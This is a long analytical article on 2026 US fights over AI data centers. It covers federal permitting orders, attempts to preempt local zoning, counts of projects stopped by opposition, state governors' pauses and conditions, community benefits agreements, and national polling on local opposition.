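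When reporters asked Vice President JD Vance about the post that day, he gave a milder version. He thought "probably 99%" of the backlash came from places where a data center meant higher electricity bills. If companies built their own power plants and sent spare electricity to the grid, he said, data centers would not be very controversial.

Trump and Vance explained the opposition differently. Companies could address a public relations problem by explaining themselves better, but addressing electric bills would require them to build differently. Neither explanation accounts for the farmers and ranchers who worry most about land and water, or for residents angry about secrecy agreements. ITIF's pollster, Seb Wride of the research firm Public First, thinks the opposition also reflects growing concern about AI in general, which an on-site power plant would not relieve.

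Trump's remarks leave room for towns to refuse data centers. He warned towns about what they would lose, without threatening to overrule them. When Texas paused new projects in August, he told Punchbowl News that the pause was "a mistake" because other communities wanted the projects. In his August 31 post, he again wrote that "there are plenty of other places that want them", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don’t build data centers will be ‘backwards’*.

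### Faster permits

Trump's main tool is Executive Order 14318, which he signed on July 23, 2025, the day the White House released the Action Plan. The order directs federal agencies to act, while the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the plan's recommendations do not bind them. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the power lines, pipelines, power plants and chip factories that support them.

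Many of the order's provisions concern the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. The order directs agencies to find or create "categorical exclusions", which are types of projects that can skip a detailed study. It also presumes that funding less than half of a project's cost does not give the government enough control to require any study.

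Other provisions speed up particular permits. The federal permitting council can publish a timetable for a data center and track whether agencies meet it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must help speed up permits by changing its rules on air, water and toxic waste. Wildlife agencies can consider ten years of common construction work in one consultation, and the Army must consider a standard permit for data centers that affect protected waters. In August 2026 the EPA eased its rules for power generation at data centers, Techstrong IT reported.

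These measures help a developer only when the project needs something from the federal government. Many data centers on private farmland need few federal approvals, so speeding those up saves little time. A federal air or water permit also doesn't give a developer the right to build on land that a county has zoned for farming. That requires county approval, and the order changes only the federal process.

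### Federal land

The order directs the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites for data centers and lets the Defense Department lease land on military bases. Levy reported that the administration also wants to convert Cold War uranium enrichment plants into combined data centers and power plants. The Navy has asked companies to bid for space on its bases.

Putting data centers on federal land is the closest the administration has come to bypassing a county board, because local governments generally cannot zone federal property. Congress could change that. AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* notes that Congress has already subjected federal facilities to state and local air pollution rules, and suggests a similar requirement for data centers on public land, including a right for local governments to refuse them.

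But federal land is useful only where it is close to fiber-optic cable and enough electricity. A company that leases part of a military base may also need service from a local utility and a state agency's approval for its water use. The lease doesn't change the zoning of neighboring farmland.

### Grid connections and private power plants

Large data centers can wait years for a connection to the grid. In December 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees wholesale electricity markets and interstate power lines, ordered the grid operator PJM to write new rules for data centers that connect directly at a power plant. The rules could help developers in PJM's region get electricity sooner. The commission has no authority to decide whether a town must accept a data center.

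The administration prefers that companies supply their own power. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, has a bill that would reduce federal regulation of data centers with their own power supply. More than 100 companies have signed the administration's voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a promise to pay for the power equipment their data centers need.

Vance's remedy, a private power plant, could ease one complaint about data centers but worsen another. It frees the developer from waiting for the utility, but it gives the town another large structure to consider, which usually needs land-use approval and its own air permit. If the plant burns gas, it can also draw opposition from people who would have tolerated a quiet data center.

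### Federal money

The order also tells the Commerce Department to arrange loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements for qualifying projects. The Action Plan urges the government to withhold funding from states with burdensome AI regulations (Lai, 2025, *White House Unveils Sweeping AI Action Plan to Boost Development*). Losing federal money might persuade a legislature to change its laws, but the laws would stay in force until it did. It is also unclear whether a county's limits on noise or building size would count as AI regulation.

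None of these measures overrides local zoning, because zoning is a state power that states delegate to cities and counties. A president can use an executive order to direct federal agencies, but not to repeal a county ordinance. Order 14318 doesn't mention local zoning, and its stated aim is only to ease "Federal regulatory burdens". The federal government could override a local refusal only through a federal law that did so or an agency acting under such a law.

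### Attempts to override state and local limits

Congress could pass such a law and has done something similar before. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which limited local zoning power over cell towers. Scott Segal of the law firm Bracewell (2026) says data centers are "too important", so he expects the country to build them whatever towns decide. His firm points to earlier federal fights with localities over gas pipelines and long-distance power lines.

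In May 2025, the House passed a version of Trump's tax and spending law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, with 215 Republican votes. It would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models or systems. The text never used the words "data center", but it defined an AI system to include "any data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that operates using AI. It exempted laws that streamline zoning and permitting for AI from the ban. The National Conference of State Legislatures warned that states would lose authority over the permitting, construction and operation of data centers.

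*Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, from the liberal advocacy group Center for American Progress Action, concludes that the measure would have ended local control of AI data centers for a decade. Horowitz, writing in The Blaze, went further and said the measure's backers wanted to block "all zoning and regulation of AI facilities". The text supports a narrower reading because it exempted generally applicable laws. A county that treated a data center like any other industrial building could probably still have refused a rezoning. A moratorium aimed only at AI data centers would have been much more likely to be blocked, and courts would have had to decide many cases in between. The Senate removed the provision before the bill became law.

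The administration has kept trying to override state AI laws but has become more careful about local control of data centers. In March 2026 it asked Congress to preempt, or override, state AI laws that it considered too restrictive. Center for American Progress Action, which opposes the effort, acknowledges that the administration's later proposals claimed to exempt local control of data centers. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, followed with a draft bill that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The draft also ordered reviews of the barriers to building infrastructure, the construction magazine ENR reported.

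Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, proposed another bill, the Protect American AI Act. It would have let data centers go ahead without full environmental reviews and given opponents only 90 days to challenge a permit, a short time when residents may not know who is building the project. It would also have restricted which courts could hear those challenges and what judges could do about a faulty review. A county could still have refused to rezone land for a data center.

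The House Judiciary Committee scheduled a vote on the data center lawsuit bill for March 26, 2026 (Davidson, 2026, *House Judiciary sets vote on data center lawsuit bill*). Earthjustice, an environmental law group, had about two days' notice. *How We Rallied a Big Coalition to Stop a Shady Data Center* describes how the group got more than 130 organizations to sign a letter against the bill in under 24 hours. The committee pulled the bill hours after receiving the letter. Earthjustice credits its own campaign, but Republicans were also divided. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, said he would vote no because "no industry deserves special treatment under the law". By June the bill had not passed the committee, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

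The SPEED Act, a bipartisan bill meant to speed up construction of AI infrastructure, did better in the House but had not passed the Senate by late August. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he was unsure that data centers needed federal legislation. By September, Congress was paying more attention to what voters disliked about data centers than to speeding up their construction. *House bill would shield consumers from energy costs tied to data centers* (Datoc and Green, 2026) reported that House leaders were planning a vote on a bill to protect households from those costs.

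Companies can also challenge state limits in court without a new law. Mondaq, a legal news site, lists possible claims that the limits conflict with the Telecommunications Act or the Federal Power Act, or interfere with interstate commerce, and expects their chances of success to vary. Some critics fear that a president could use emergency powers to override zoning, and AI Now Institute's *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power* asks Congress to prohibit that.

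In early December 2026, no federal law overrode local zoning for data centers. Former senator Kyrsten Sinema had warned Chandler, Arizona, that Washington might push a project through, but the federal government still does not have that power. Democrats won control of Congress in November, which makes such a law harder to pass. Trump's newest idea is a tax on American companies that build data centers in other countries. He said on November 20 that it would be "tremendous", but he gave no details and said he had not yet discussed it with his staff.

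### Do local refusals reduce capacity, or move it?

The administration's argument depends on the claim that local refusals leave the country with less computing power. Several organizations count the projects that opponents have stopped, but they count different things.

Data Center Watch, a research group, counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Between April and June 2025 it found 20, worth $98 billion, in 11 states. That was two-thirds of the projects it was tracking, according to Tran. In the first quarter of 2026 it found at least 75, The National (2026) reported. Green's figure of nearly $130 billion covers the same quarter. The number of projects almost quadrupled but their total value rose by only a third, so the average value fell from about $4.9 billion to $1.7 billion. Opponents may have begun to block or delay smaller projects, or a few huge ones may have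 inflated the 2025 total.

Heatmap Pro's count of cancellations is stricter. According to an earlier article in Reason (2026), it includes proposals that officials rejected or that developers dropped because of local opposition, but not delays. Heatmap Pro counted 25 cancellations in 2025, up from six in 2024. *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, gives a total value of more than $100 billion for projects that public opposition has "stalled or blocked", without separating stalled projects from blocked ones.

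| Who counted | Period | What the count includes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2025 | Projects blocked or delayed | 20 projects, $98 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Projects blocked or delayed | At least 75 projects |
| Heatmap Pro | All of 2025 | Proposals rejected, or dropped after opposition | 25 proposals |
| Heatmap Pro | Up to August 2026 | Counties and municipalities with restrictions or bans | More than 530 places |
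| National Security Institute | Up to October 2026 | Projects stalled or blocked | More than $100 billion |

Data Center Watch found almost as many affected projects in three months of 2025 as Heatmap found cancelled in the whole year, probably in large part because Data Center Watch also counts delays. A project that remains delayed could appear in more than one quarterly total. The dollar figures are the announced costs of entire projects, which companies would spend over several years, so comparing them with the $700 billion that the five biggest builders expected to spend in 2026 would not show what share of it opponents had stopped.

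None of the totals subtracts projects that moved to another town, so the national loss looks larger than it is. The totals also leave out projects that developers never proposed because they expected a fight, which has the opposite effect.

In February, Clark and Halsey (2026), two researchers at the California Institute of Technology, argued in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* that local opposition matters less than it appears to. The biggest companies prefer to expand campuses they already have, where they don't need a new town's support, and their main bottleneck is connecting to the grid. Opposition mostly hurts smaller companies looking for new sites, and even they have alternatives if their customers can tolerate a slight delay in moving data. Some places still want the business. Goochland County, Virginia, for example, created a special technology zone that avoids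 a fight over each approval.

The scale of construction supports the administration's case. At the end of 2025, companies had 25.3 gigawatts of data center capacity under construction in the Americas, most of it in the United States, according to CoStar, a real estate information company. CoStar estimates that one gigawatt can power more than 700,000 homes. Some communities still approved very large projects in 2026. The county commission in Box Elder, Utah, voted unanimously to advance a 40,000-acre data center despite local protests, and officials gave national security as one of their reasons, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026).

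But Clark and Halsey wrote before the largest wave of opposition. They noted that Texas had seen no cancellations, but six months later the state paused new projects. By November the Associated Press was calling the blocking of municipal permits "a bottleneck" in ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). The two bottlenecks can also make each other worse. A parcel beside a power line with spare capacity is hard to replace, so a refusal there may delay a developer by years, compared with a few months at an ordinary site.

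Up to early 2026, local refusals seem mostly to have delayed or moved projects, while the grid limited how fast the biggest companies could build. That becomes less certain as whole states start to pause construction, because a developer can get around a hostile county more easily than a hostile state. Some supporters of building accept that projects move. William Beard of the Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank in Arizona, co-wrote a report arguing that restrictive zoning does not, in the words of Intellectual Conservative's *Goldwater Institute Warns that Local Overregulation is Stopping Growth of Data Centers*, "eliminate demand for digital services". This is a sound objection to a town that hopes to stop AI by refusing one building, but if the demand simply moves to another town, the refusal has not made the country lose the race with China.

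### Would the capacity go abroad?

Trump says both that other American communities want the projects and that China will benefit if towns refuse them. Both can be true only if willing towns are running short, or if moving a project takes long enough to help China. He made the claim about China more directly in November, when he said of data centers that go to other countries, "China will take all of them" (Andrews and Wegmann, 2026, *Trump Says He Will Penalize Companies That Build Data Centers*).

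The Gulf states are a more plausible destination for American companies than China is, and Backemeyer and IFP are right that this carries some risk. A foreign government could gain influence over computing that American companies depend on, and American agencies would find that computing harder to guard. But companies also build abroad to serve customers there, so not every new center in the Gulf is one that an American town turned away. If Trump did impose a heavy tax on foreign data centers, an American town's refusal would be less likely to send computing overseas. The export ban in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is also meant to keep companies from moving computing abroad.

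A delay matters more if the AI race with China is close. Trump told reporters in November that the United States was "10 years ahead of China in chipmaking". Even if the lead is half that, a one-year pause in a few counties is unlikely to give China the lead. His officials could answer that chips are useless without electricity, where the Action Plan says China has the advantage. That is a good argument for building power plants and transmission lines quickly, but a weaker one for putting a data center on any particular farm.

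China can also gain computing power through smuggling, which approving more data centers in the US would not stop. Rainey noted that advanced Nvidia processors had ended up in China despite a law against selling them there.

Some data centers contribute more to national security than others. Under Trump's order, a project can qualify for federal help by protecting national security, but using more than 100 megawatts or committing $500 million is also enough. A center that generates advertising images could meet either of those last two tests. A town asked to accept a data center out of patriotism would need to know what it is for, and developers often refuse to say.

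*The data center panic is winning while China cheers* (2026), an opinion column by Brad Polumbo in the Washington Examiner, argues that people are so misinformed about water and electricity that they would sooner live near a coal plant than near what is "literally just a warehouse full of computers". Some fears are exaggerated, but this description leaves out the gas turbines and diesel generators that can come with a data center. It also doesn't address residents who understand what a data center does and object to that.

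### Republicans between Trump and their voters

On August 18, 2026, the week Trump said he would "absolutely" want a data center, the Republican Senate campaign committee warned AI companies operating in Ohio in a memo that Senator Jon Husted could lose his seat over data centers. His Democratic opponent, Sherrod Brown, was running ads that called Husted the "face of data centers in Ohio". "Brown is using it because it works", the committee wrote, calling data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". It told the companies that if Husted lost and data centers got the blame, politicians around the country would "not go near the next one".

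The committee also suggested that voters might prefer a Republican who set conditions on data centers to a Democrat who wanted to stop construction altogether. The Republican would allow a data center only if the community approved it in a local vote and the company paid for its own power and water. Trump could accept the payment condition, but a local vote would give residents a veto, which is hard to reconcile with any federal attempt to override them. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* reported that Husted, an early champion of data centers, had introduced a bill to make their operators pay for added electricity and water costs.

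Opposition among Trump's own supporters explains the committee's worry. A Fox News poll in July found that 60% of Republicans, and 53% of voters who identify with Trump's MAGA movement, opposed a data center in their area. Voters can oppose a local data center and still want the country to beat China. Shelley Luther, a Republican state representative in Texas, told Trump officials at a meeting that data centers were "essential to America's future" but "cannot come at the expense of rural communities", according to AM 1070 The Answer's *Texas Republicans at odds with Trump AI expansion goals into rural areas*. Helen Kerwin, another Republican in the Texas House, wanted the state to remain competitive in AI but also asked Governor Greg Abbott for an immediate pause.

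Some Republicans oppose the policy while taking care not to oppose Trump. James Fishback, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida, began a post with "I respect President Trump, but". He promised that the state, and "not the tech bros", would decide what gets built there, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Dawn Vogel, a Republican supervisor who backed a local moratorium, said that without water to drink "you don't have humans to use the data", and that the issue was neither Republican nor Democratic.

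Members of Congress have had more trouble, because they have voting records. Representative Tom Tiffany, whom Trump endorsed for governor of Wisconsin, called data centers "exciting new technology" in January. By August his ads were calling his opponent "Data Center David Crowley", and his campaign website promised communities "the final say". Tiffany had voted for the SPEED Act and for a 2025 tax bill that would have restricted state and local AI laws. Crowley said Tiffany was "trying to run away from his record". Representative Tom Barrett of Michigan, who also voted for the 2025 bill, campaigned on protecting local control too. Some members may not have thought of data centers when they voted for the AI provision, which didn't mention them and was part of a very large bill, or they may have changed their minds since.

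James Henson, who directs the nonpartisan Texas Politics Project, called the White House "tone deaf at best" and indifferent to other Republican candidates at worst. After the party's heavy losses in November, Trump told reporters that the result would have been "a whole different story" with his own name on the ballot. He kept urging towns to make the companies pay, "but don't shut them off".

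## The case for building on conditions, and what governors have done

Trump wants towns to make the companies pay, but leaves each town to negotiate its own deal. Supporters of a middle position want government to set conditions in advance. They would allow a data center if its owner pays for its power, limits its water use, discloses its plans, gives up some subsidies and wins the consent of people nearby. Levy reported in August that several states were writing such conditions into their permit and tax-exemption rules, often under governors who had once courted the industry.

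### The argument for conditions

Many of the complaints at zoning hearings are about the terms on which a data center is built. A company that buys its own substation, recirculates its cooling water, identifies itself at the first meeting and pays ordinary taxes addresses many of them, and the town still gets the construction work and the tax base. A town that refuses the project avoids its burdens but loses the investment. In a statement published in the Office of the Pennsylvania Governor's *A Model for the Nation*, Sean McGarvey, president of North America's Building Trades Unions, said of community benefits, environmental safeguards, affordable energy and construction careers that "we do not have to choose among them".

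States are also better placed than towns to demand these things, because a developer who dislikes one town's terms can try the next town but would still face the state's terms there.

Conditions can also weed out projects that developers don't seriously intend to build. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, has requests to connect about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak demand, and about 90% of the new requests come from data centers. Regulators and people in the industry suspect that much of the requested capacity is speculative, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. Texas now asks developers in the first group under study to commit $50,000 per megawatt, or $15 million for a 300-megawatt campus. Serious builders can afford that, but it may deter developers who are only holding a place in line. Fewer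 speculative proposals would also mean fewer local disputes over projects that would never be built.

The conditions offer little to people who object to AI itself or to losing farmland, although surveys show that conditions change some minds.

### New York: an order and a stronger bill

Governor Kathy Hochul's Executive Order 62, signed on July 14, is narrower than the one-year ban on large data centers that news reports often describe. According to *New York State E.O. 62*, a summary in the newsletter ISOC LIVE, the order requires the state's environmental department to hold applications for discretionary permits from data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more, unless the department had already found the application complete. It does not affect local permits or facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. A project that needs no discretionary state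 environmental permit could still go ahead if its town agreed.

The hold lasts until the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, finishes a statewide environmental study. Hochul expects this to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, as Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out. Meanwhile, agencies are to review the rules on water withdrawals and consider a fund that data centers would pay into up front for grid improvements.

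The legislature had already passed a stricter bill on June 4, the Responsible Data Center Development Act (S10642), by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would stop state environmental permits for a fixed period of one year. It would apply to data centers of 20 megawatts or more, including medium-sized ones that Hochul's order doesn't cover, but not to projects already under construction.

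The bill would also have more lasting effects than Hochul's order. Mintz's *New York Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium, Awaiting Governor's Signature* (2026) describes new standards on labor, energy efficiency, transparency and ratepayer protection, some of which would apply to existing data centers. The order mostly directs agencies to study such rules, and a governor can withdraw an order without the legislature's approval. Assemblymember Anna Kelles still called the order "a step in the right direction" in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*.

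The bill was still awaiting Hochul's decision on September 2 (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*). New York's legislature can take until December to send a bill to the governor. Hochul estimates that the permit pause will last until around mid-2027.

### Texas: two directives

Governor Greg Abbott of Texas acted twice on data centers, and two Associated Press reports published a day apart in August each describe one of his actions. Weissert and Montoya Bryan wrote that he had halted approvals until audits were finished. Levy wrote that he had ordered regulators to protect Texans from higher bills and promised tougher laws.

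On June 10, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told the Public Utility Commission to make data centers pay the full cost of the electrical equipment that serves them, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026). He also pledged to work with lawmakers in 2027 on water-efficient cooling, setbacks, noise and an end to "outdated tax incentives". On August 3, he told the commission and ERCOT to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before any could move forward. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), from the same office, lists what each project must disclose, including its owners, subsidies, power and water sources, and protections for neighbors.

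The August directive was a letter to regulators that takes effect through ERCOT's control over who may draw power from the grid. ERCOT (2026) told the commission that it had stopped giving final approval to data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. Seventeen of them, with a combined peak demand of 6,608 megawatts, had completed every other step. Projects between 25 and 75 megawatts could keep connecting. The commission also let ERCOT keep processing the larger projects during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury, so the pause mainly delays the last step. Before the election, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits, The Texas Tribune reported. The extension could affect data centers that plan to burn their own gas for power and never join the grid.

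ERCOT is conducting two reviews, and only one has clear consequences. In the first, ERCOT checks whether a developer has land, contracts, equipment on order and money. A project that fails this review, or doesn't answer, loses its place in the first group ERCOT is studying. In the second, ERCOT asks developers about effects on the community, but its plan sets no standard that a project has to meet. Under the plan, a developer could apparently report heavy water use and keep its place.

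ERCOT promised both reports for December 10, a week before the commission's meeting. On December 7, Focal News' *ERCOT to Release Audit on AI Data Centers' Impact* (2026) reported that the audit was still expected that week. One of Abbott's promises has also reached the legislature. Senator Joan Huffman, a Republican, filed a bill on November 10 to repeal the state's tax exemptions for data centers, according to KXXV's *Senator Joan Huffman files legislation that would repeal tax exemptions* (2026).

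### Pennsylvania and Maine

Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, has set terms for data centers without ordering a pause. He once called a deal with Amazon "an indicator of all that we can be" (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026). In February 2026 he announced the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) standards, which cover energy costs, openness with the community, jobs and the environment. Developers who meet them can get faster permits, certain tax benefits and help coordinating their projects, according to the PA Chamber's *Gov. Shapiro Announces Updated GRID Standards for Data Center Development*.

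Shapiro put the standards into an executive order in August, and by then his tone had changed. At the signing, he said that speculative developers were being aggressive with township officials and "bullying" residents, and that the order would "stop bad projects", Smart Cities Dive reported. But according to Weissert and Montoya Bryan, a project that falls short of the standards only loses its priority for permits and its access to tax exemptions. A developer who can do without both can apparently still build.

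HB 2650, which would write the standards into law, would also apply to developers who want state tax benefits, according to *Legislation to Codify Governor Shapiro's GRID Standards Introduced in Pennsylvania House*, from the Office of the Pennsylvania Governor. Pennsylvania's two-year legislative session ended on November 30, and any bill that had not passed by then has to be reintroduced.

Maine's Democratic governor, Janet Mills, said she supported a pause on large data centers but vetoed the bill that would have imposed one. The bill, LD 307, would have stopped permits for data centers above 20 megawatts until November 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Mills would have signed it if it had exempted a $550 million project at a former paper mill in Jay. She wrote in her veto letter, quoted in NTD's *Maine Governor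 Vetoes Landmark Legislation to Temporarily Ban Data Centers*, that she expected the project to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. The bill's sponsor, Melanie Sachs, replied that exempting one project exposed every ratepayer to risk.

The legislature upheld the veto the following week, so the statewide pause did not take effect. Maine was left with an advisory council on data centers, which Mills created by executive order, and a new law limiting data centers' access to business incentives.

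| Act | What it legally does | What it leaves alone | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Executive Order 62 | Holds state environmental permits at 50 megawatts and above | Local permits, and applications already complete | Lasts until a state study is finished |
| New York, S10642 | Would stop those permits for a year at 20 megawatts and above, and add lasting rules | Projects under construction | Passed; unsigned on September 2 |
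| Texas, June 10 directive | Tells regulators to charge data centers for their grid equipment | Tax exemptions, which only legislators can repeal | Repeal bill filed on November 10 |
| Texas, August 3 directive | Withholds final grid approval at 75 megawatts and above | Smaller projects | Audit reports due on December 10 |
| Pennsylvania, Executive Order 2026-05 | Ties state help to the GRID standards | Developers who want no state help | Signed in August |
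| Maine, LD 307 | Would have stopped permits above 20 megawatts until November 2027 | Smaller projects | Vetoed in April; veto upheld |

A governor's party is a poor predictor of how strict these measures were. Abbott, the only Republican of the four, held up projects that were otherwise ready to switch on. Shapiro set conditions on state help, and Mills blocked a bill that nearly all Democratic legislators had supported.

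### Objections from opponents and from builders

Opponents doubt that anyone will enforce the conditions. "Guidelines from the governor aren't laws," Gina Hinojosa, Abbott's Democratic challenger, said in her campaign's *Hinojosa on Data Center Companies Supporting Abbott's Data Center Plan* (2026). She asked what would happen on November 4, the day after the election, and wanted a moratorium instead. Her suspicion about the timing has some basis. Inside Climate News reported that ERCOT had already planned a similar check and only moved it forward, and the schedule put off any approval of a large data center until after the vote.

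The record on disclosure is also poor. In April, Texas agencies sent data center operators a survey about their water and electricity use, and only 28 companies had answered by late August. Abbott's office has since announced that several companies, including Stack Infrastructure and Anthropic, will follow his guidelines, which it says "are working" (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026). Companies can easily promise to comply before anyone has measured their use. The threat of losing a place in the queue may get more answers than the April survey did, but disclosing water use doesn't reduce it.

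The conditions do not address the concerns of some people affected by the buildout. Aaron Games, a cattle rancher in Burnet County, told a Texas House committee that he did not want a high-voltage line for data centers to cross his family's land. A data center could meet every condition on Abbott's list and still need that line.

Builders fear delay, and they fear not knowing how long it will last even more. Abbott did not say in his letter whether the audit covered the whole queue, or whether a project that passed could proceed before the others had finished, according to Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit* (2026). Another law firm, Troutman Pepper Locke, advised companies to check which of their contracts allowed a party to withdraw. In New York, Bisnow put the value of the halted development at $10 billion in the headline of *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide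 Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026).

They also complain of a patchwork of rules. Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center* counts more than 300 bills that legislators have filed on data centers. In New York and Texas alone, measures apply to data centers starting at 20, 50 or 75 megawatts. But large companies already deal with taxes and utility rules that differ from state to state, and it is harder for them to plan for rules that change after they have bought the land.

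Legislation would partly meet both objections, because opponents want conditions that a governor can't quietly drop after an election, and builders want the conditions to still apply when they finish.

### Community benefits agreements

The New York and Texas orders do little about local consent. Hochul's order leaves towns' powers unchanged. In the Texas order, Abbott asks developers what they are doing for their neighbors, but not whether the neighbors agreed. One way to seek consent is a community benefits agreement, a contract in which a developer promises specific benefits in return for a community's support, or at least an end to its opposition. The developer may sign it with the local government, residents' organizations, or both.

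Hochul's order requires the state's development agency to write a guide to these bargains. Its suggestions must include funds for energy bills, child care and schools; money for wastewater plants or broadband; local hiring; and public reporting. Towns can use the guide in negotiations, but developers don't have to accept its recommendations.

Companies often offer money without such a contract. Weissert and Montoya Bryan reported that technology companies have donated to city programs in Lincoln, Nebraska. Oracle has pledged $50 million for water and wastewater systems around Project Jupiter in New Mexico. A donation gives the town nothing to enforce later, and a pledge is hard to enforce unless it is part of a binding agreement.

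An enforceable agreement names who can sue, because residents who did not sign it usually can't unless it gives them that right. It also needs promises that a court can measure, such as a decibel limit at the property line, with a meter that the town can read. A promise to "minimize noise" is nearly useless. Each broken promise should carry a stated penalty, such as a fixed payment or the loss of a tax cut, ideally backed by a bond so that the town doesn't have to pursue the developer for the money.

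Data center developers often work through proxy companies, so who signs the agreement matters more than usual. A shell company with no assets has little to lose by breaking its promises. The town therefore needs a guarantee from the parent company and a clause that binds any later buyer of the site. It also needs to finish the agreement before the rezoning vote, because the developer has much less reason to bargain afterwards.

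Even a well-drafted agreement has limits. Federal courts require that anything a government demands in exchange for a land-use permit be connected to the harm the project would do and roughly proportional to it. Private groups can ask for more, but a group that signs may not represent the people who live closest. Its members may also have promised to stop objecting while their neighbors keep objecting.

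### Where a pause for writing rules belongs

Supporters of conditions and outright opponents can both vote for a moratorium, so the way the pause ends is a better guide to its purpose than the vote. Maine's would have expired on a set date, and Mills saw no contradiction in wanting both a pause and the Jay data center. The Texas pause ends with an audit, and New York's with a study, while agencies work out terms for the projects that follow. These pauses fit the conditional position. The pause in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is much closer to opposition, because it would last until Congress had regulated AI products and protected jobs, which could take many years, and some of the bill's supporters doubt that the industry can ever operate safely.

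New York's order is the least certain of the three, because it has no deadline and the state controls how quickly the study proceeds. It also treats good and bad projects alike. A developer ready to meet every condition today would get faster permits from Shapiro but have to wait under Hochul's order. The best argument for making everyone wait is that New York has not yet decided what conditions to set, and a data center may run for decades under the terms on which it was approved. When the study is finished, people who wanted better rules will expect the state to resume issuing permits, and people who wanted no data centers will need another reason to block those permits.

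## How far Republicans and Democrats agree in the polls

By the summer of 2026, national polls showed more Americans opposing a local data center than supporting one. The share opposed ranged from 46% to 75%, depending on the pollster and how the question was asked. The highest figure comes from Heatmap Pro's August poll, which Kolhatkar cited.

### The Heatmap Pro poll

The polling firm Embold Research ran the survey from August 8 to 13, texting people a link to an online questionnaire. The 2,045 respondents were registered voters from all 50 states and Washington, D.C., and the margin of error was 2.3 percentage points. Common Dreams reported that 61% of all respondents said they would "strongly" oppose a data center near home, which is most of the three-quarters who opposed one.

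Heatmap had asked the question in the same words three times before. In August 2025, 43% of voters supported a data center and 42% opposed one. Opposition rose to 51% in February 2026 and 70% in May. Over the year, the share who would strongly support a data center fell from 13% to 4%. Adam Carlson, a founding partner of Zenith Polls, wrote, "I don't think I've ever seen public opinion shift this quickly on an issue".

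NationofChange reports net support for a nearby data center (the percentage in favor minus the percentage opposed) as minus 43 among Republicans, minus 65 among independents and minus 75 among Democrats. These figures don't show the total percentage opposed, but most Republicans in the poll almost certainly opposed one. Fewer than half could have been opposed only if less than 7% were in favor and more than 43% had no view, which is very unlikely.

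Net support among rural voters was minus 63, well below the figure for Republicans, although rural areas tend to vote Republican. Most planned data centers are in rural areas, so rural voters have more reason to imagine one near their homes.

### What other pollsters found

Most other national polls have found smaller majorities against local data centers. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that 71% of adults opposed an AI data center in their area in March, while barely a quarter were in favor. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* put opposition at 63% among voters in July, and TechRadar (2026) reported 69% in a Decision Desk poll. At the end of August, YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) put opposition at nearly two-thirds.

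Other surveys found less opposition. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61% of adults were opposed and a quarter took neither side in a June and July survey. An August poll that Public First conducted for ITIF found 46% opposed and 26% in favor. In a July poll that Public First ran for POLITICO, 53% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 opposed data centers within three miles of home, compared with 33% of Trump voters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026).

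Texas is another exception. Its Republicans split 45% to 43% in August over "a data center in your community", according to the Texas Politics Project's *In general, do you support or oppose the construction* (2026).

The Pew Research Center surveyed a much larger sample, 10,548 adults, and asked mainly about the effects of data centers. In August, 54% said data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January (Kennedy, 2026, *More Americans now say data centers are negative for the environment*). Half said they were mostly bad for home energy costs, and 49% said the same about the quality of life nearby. A majority would be uncomfortable if a new one opened in their area.

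Two weeks after the November election, 57% of likely voters opposed a data center in their community, up from 52% in July, and 35% supported one, according to Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*.

| Poll | When (2026) | Who answered | What it asked about | Result, with party figures where available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
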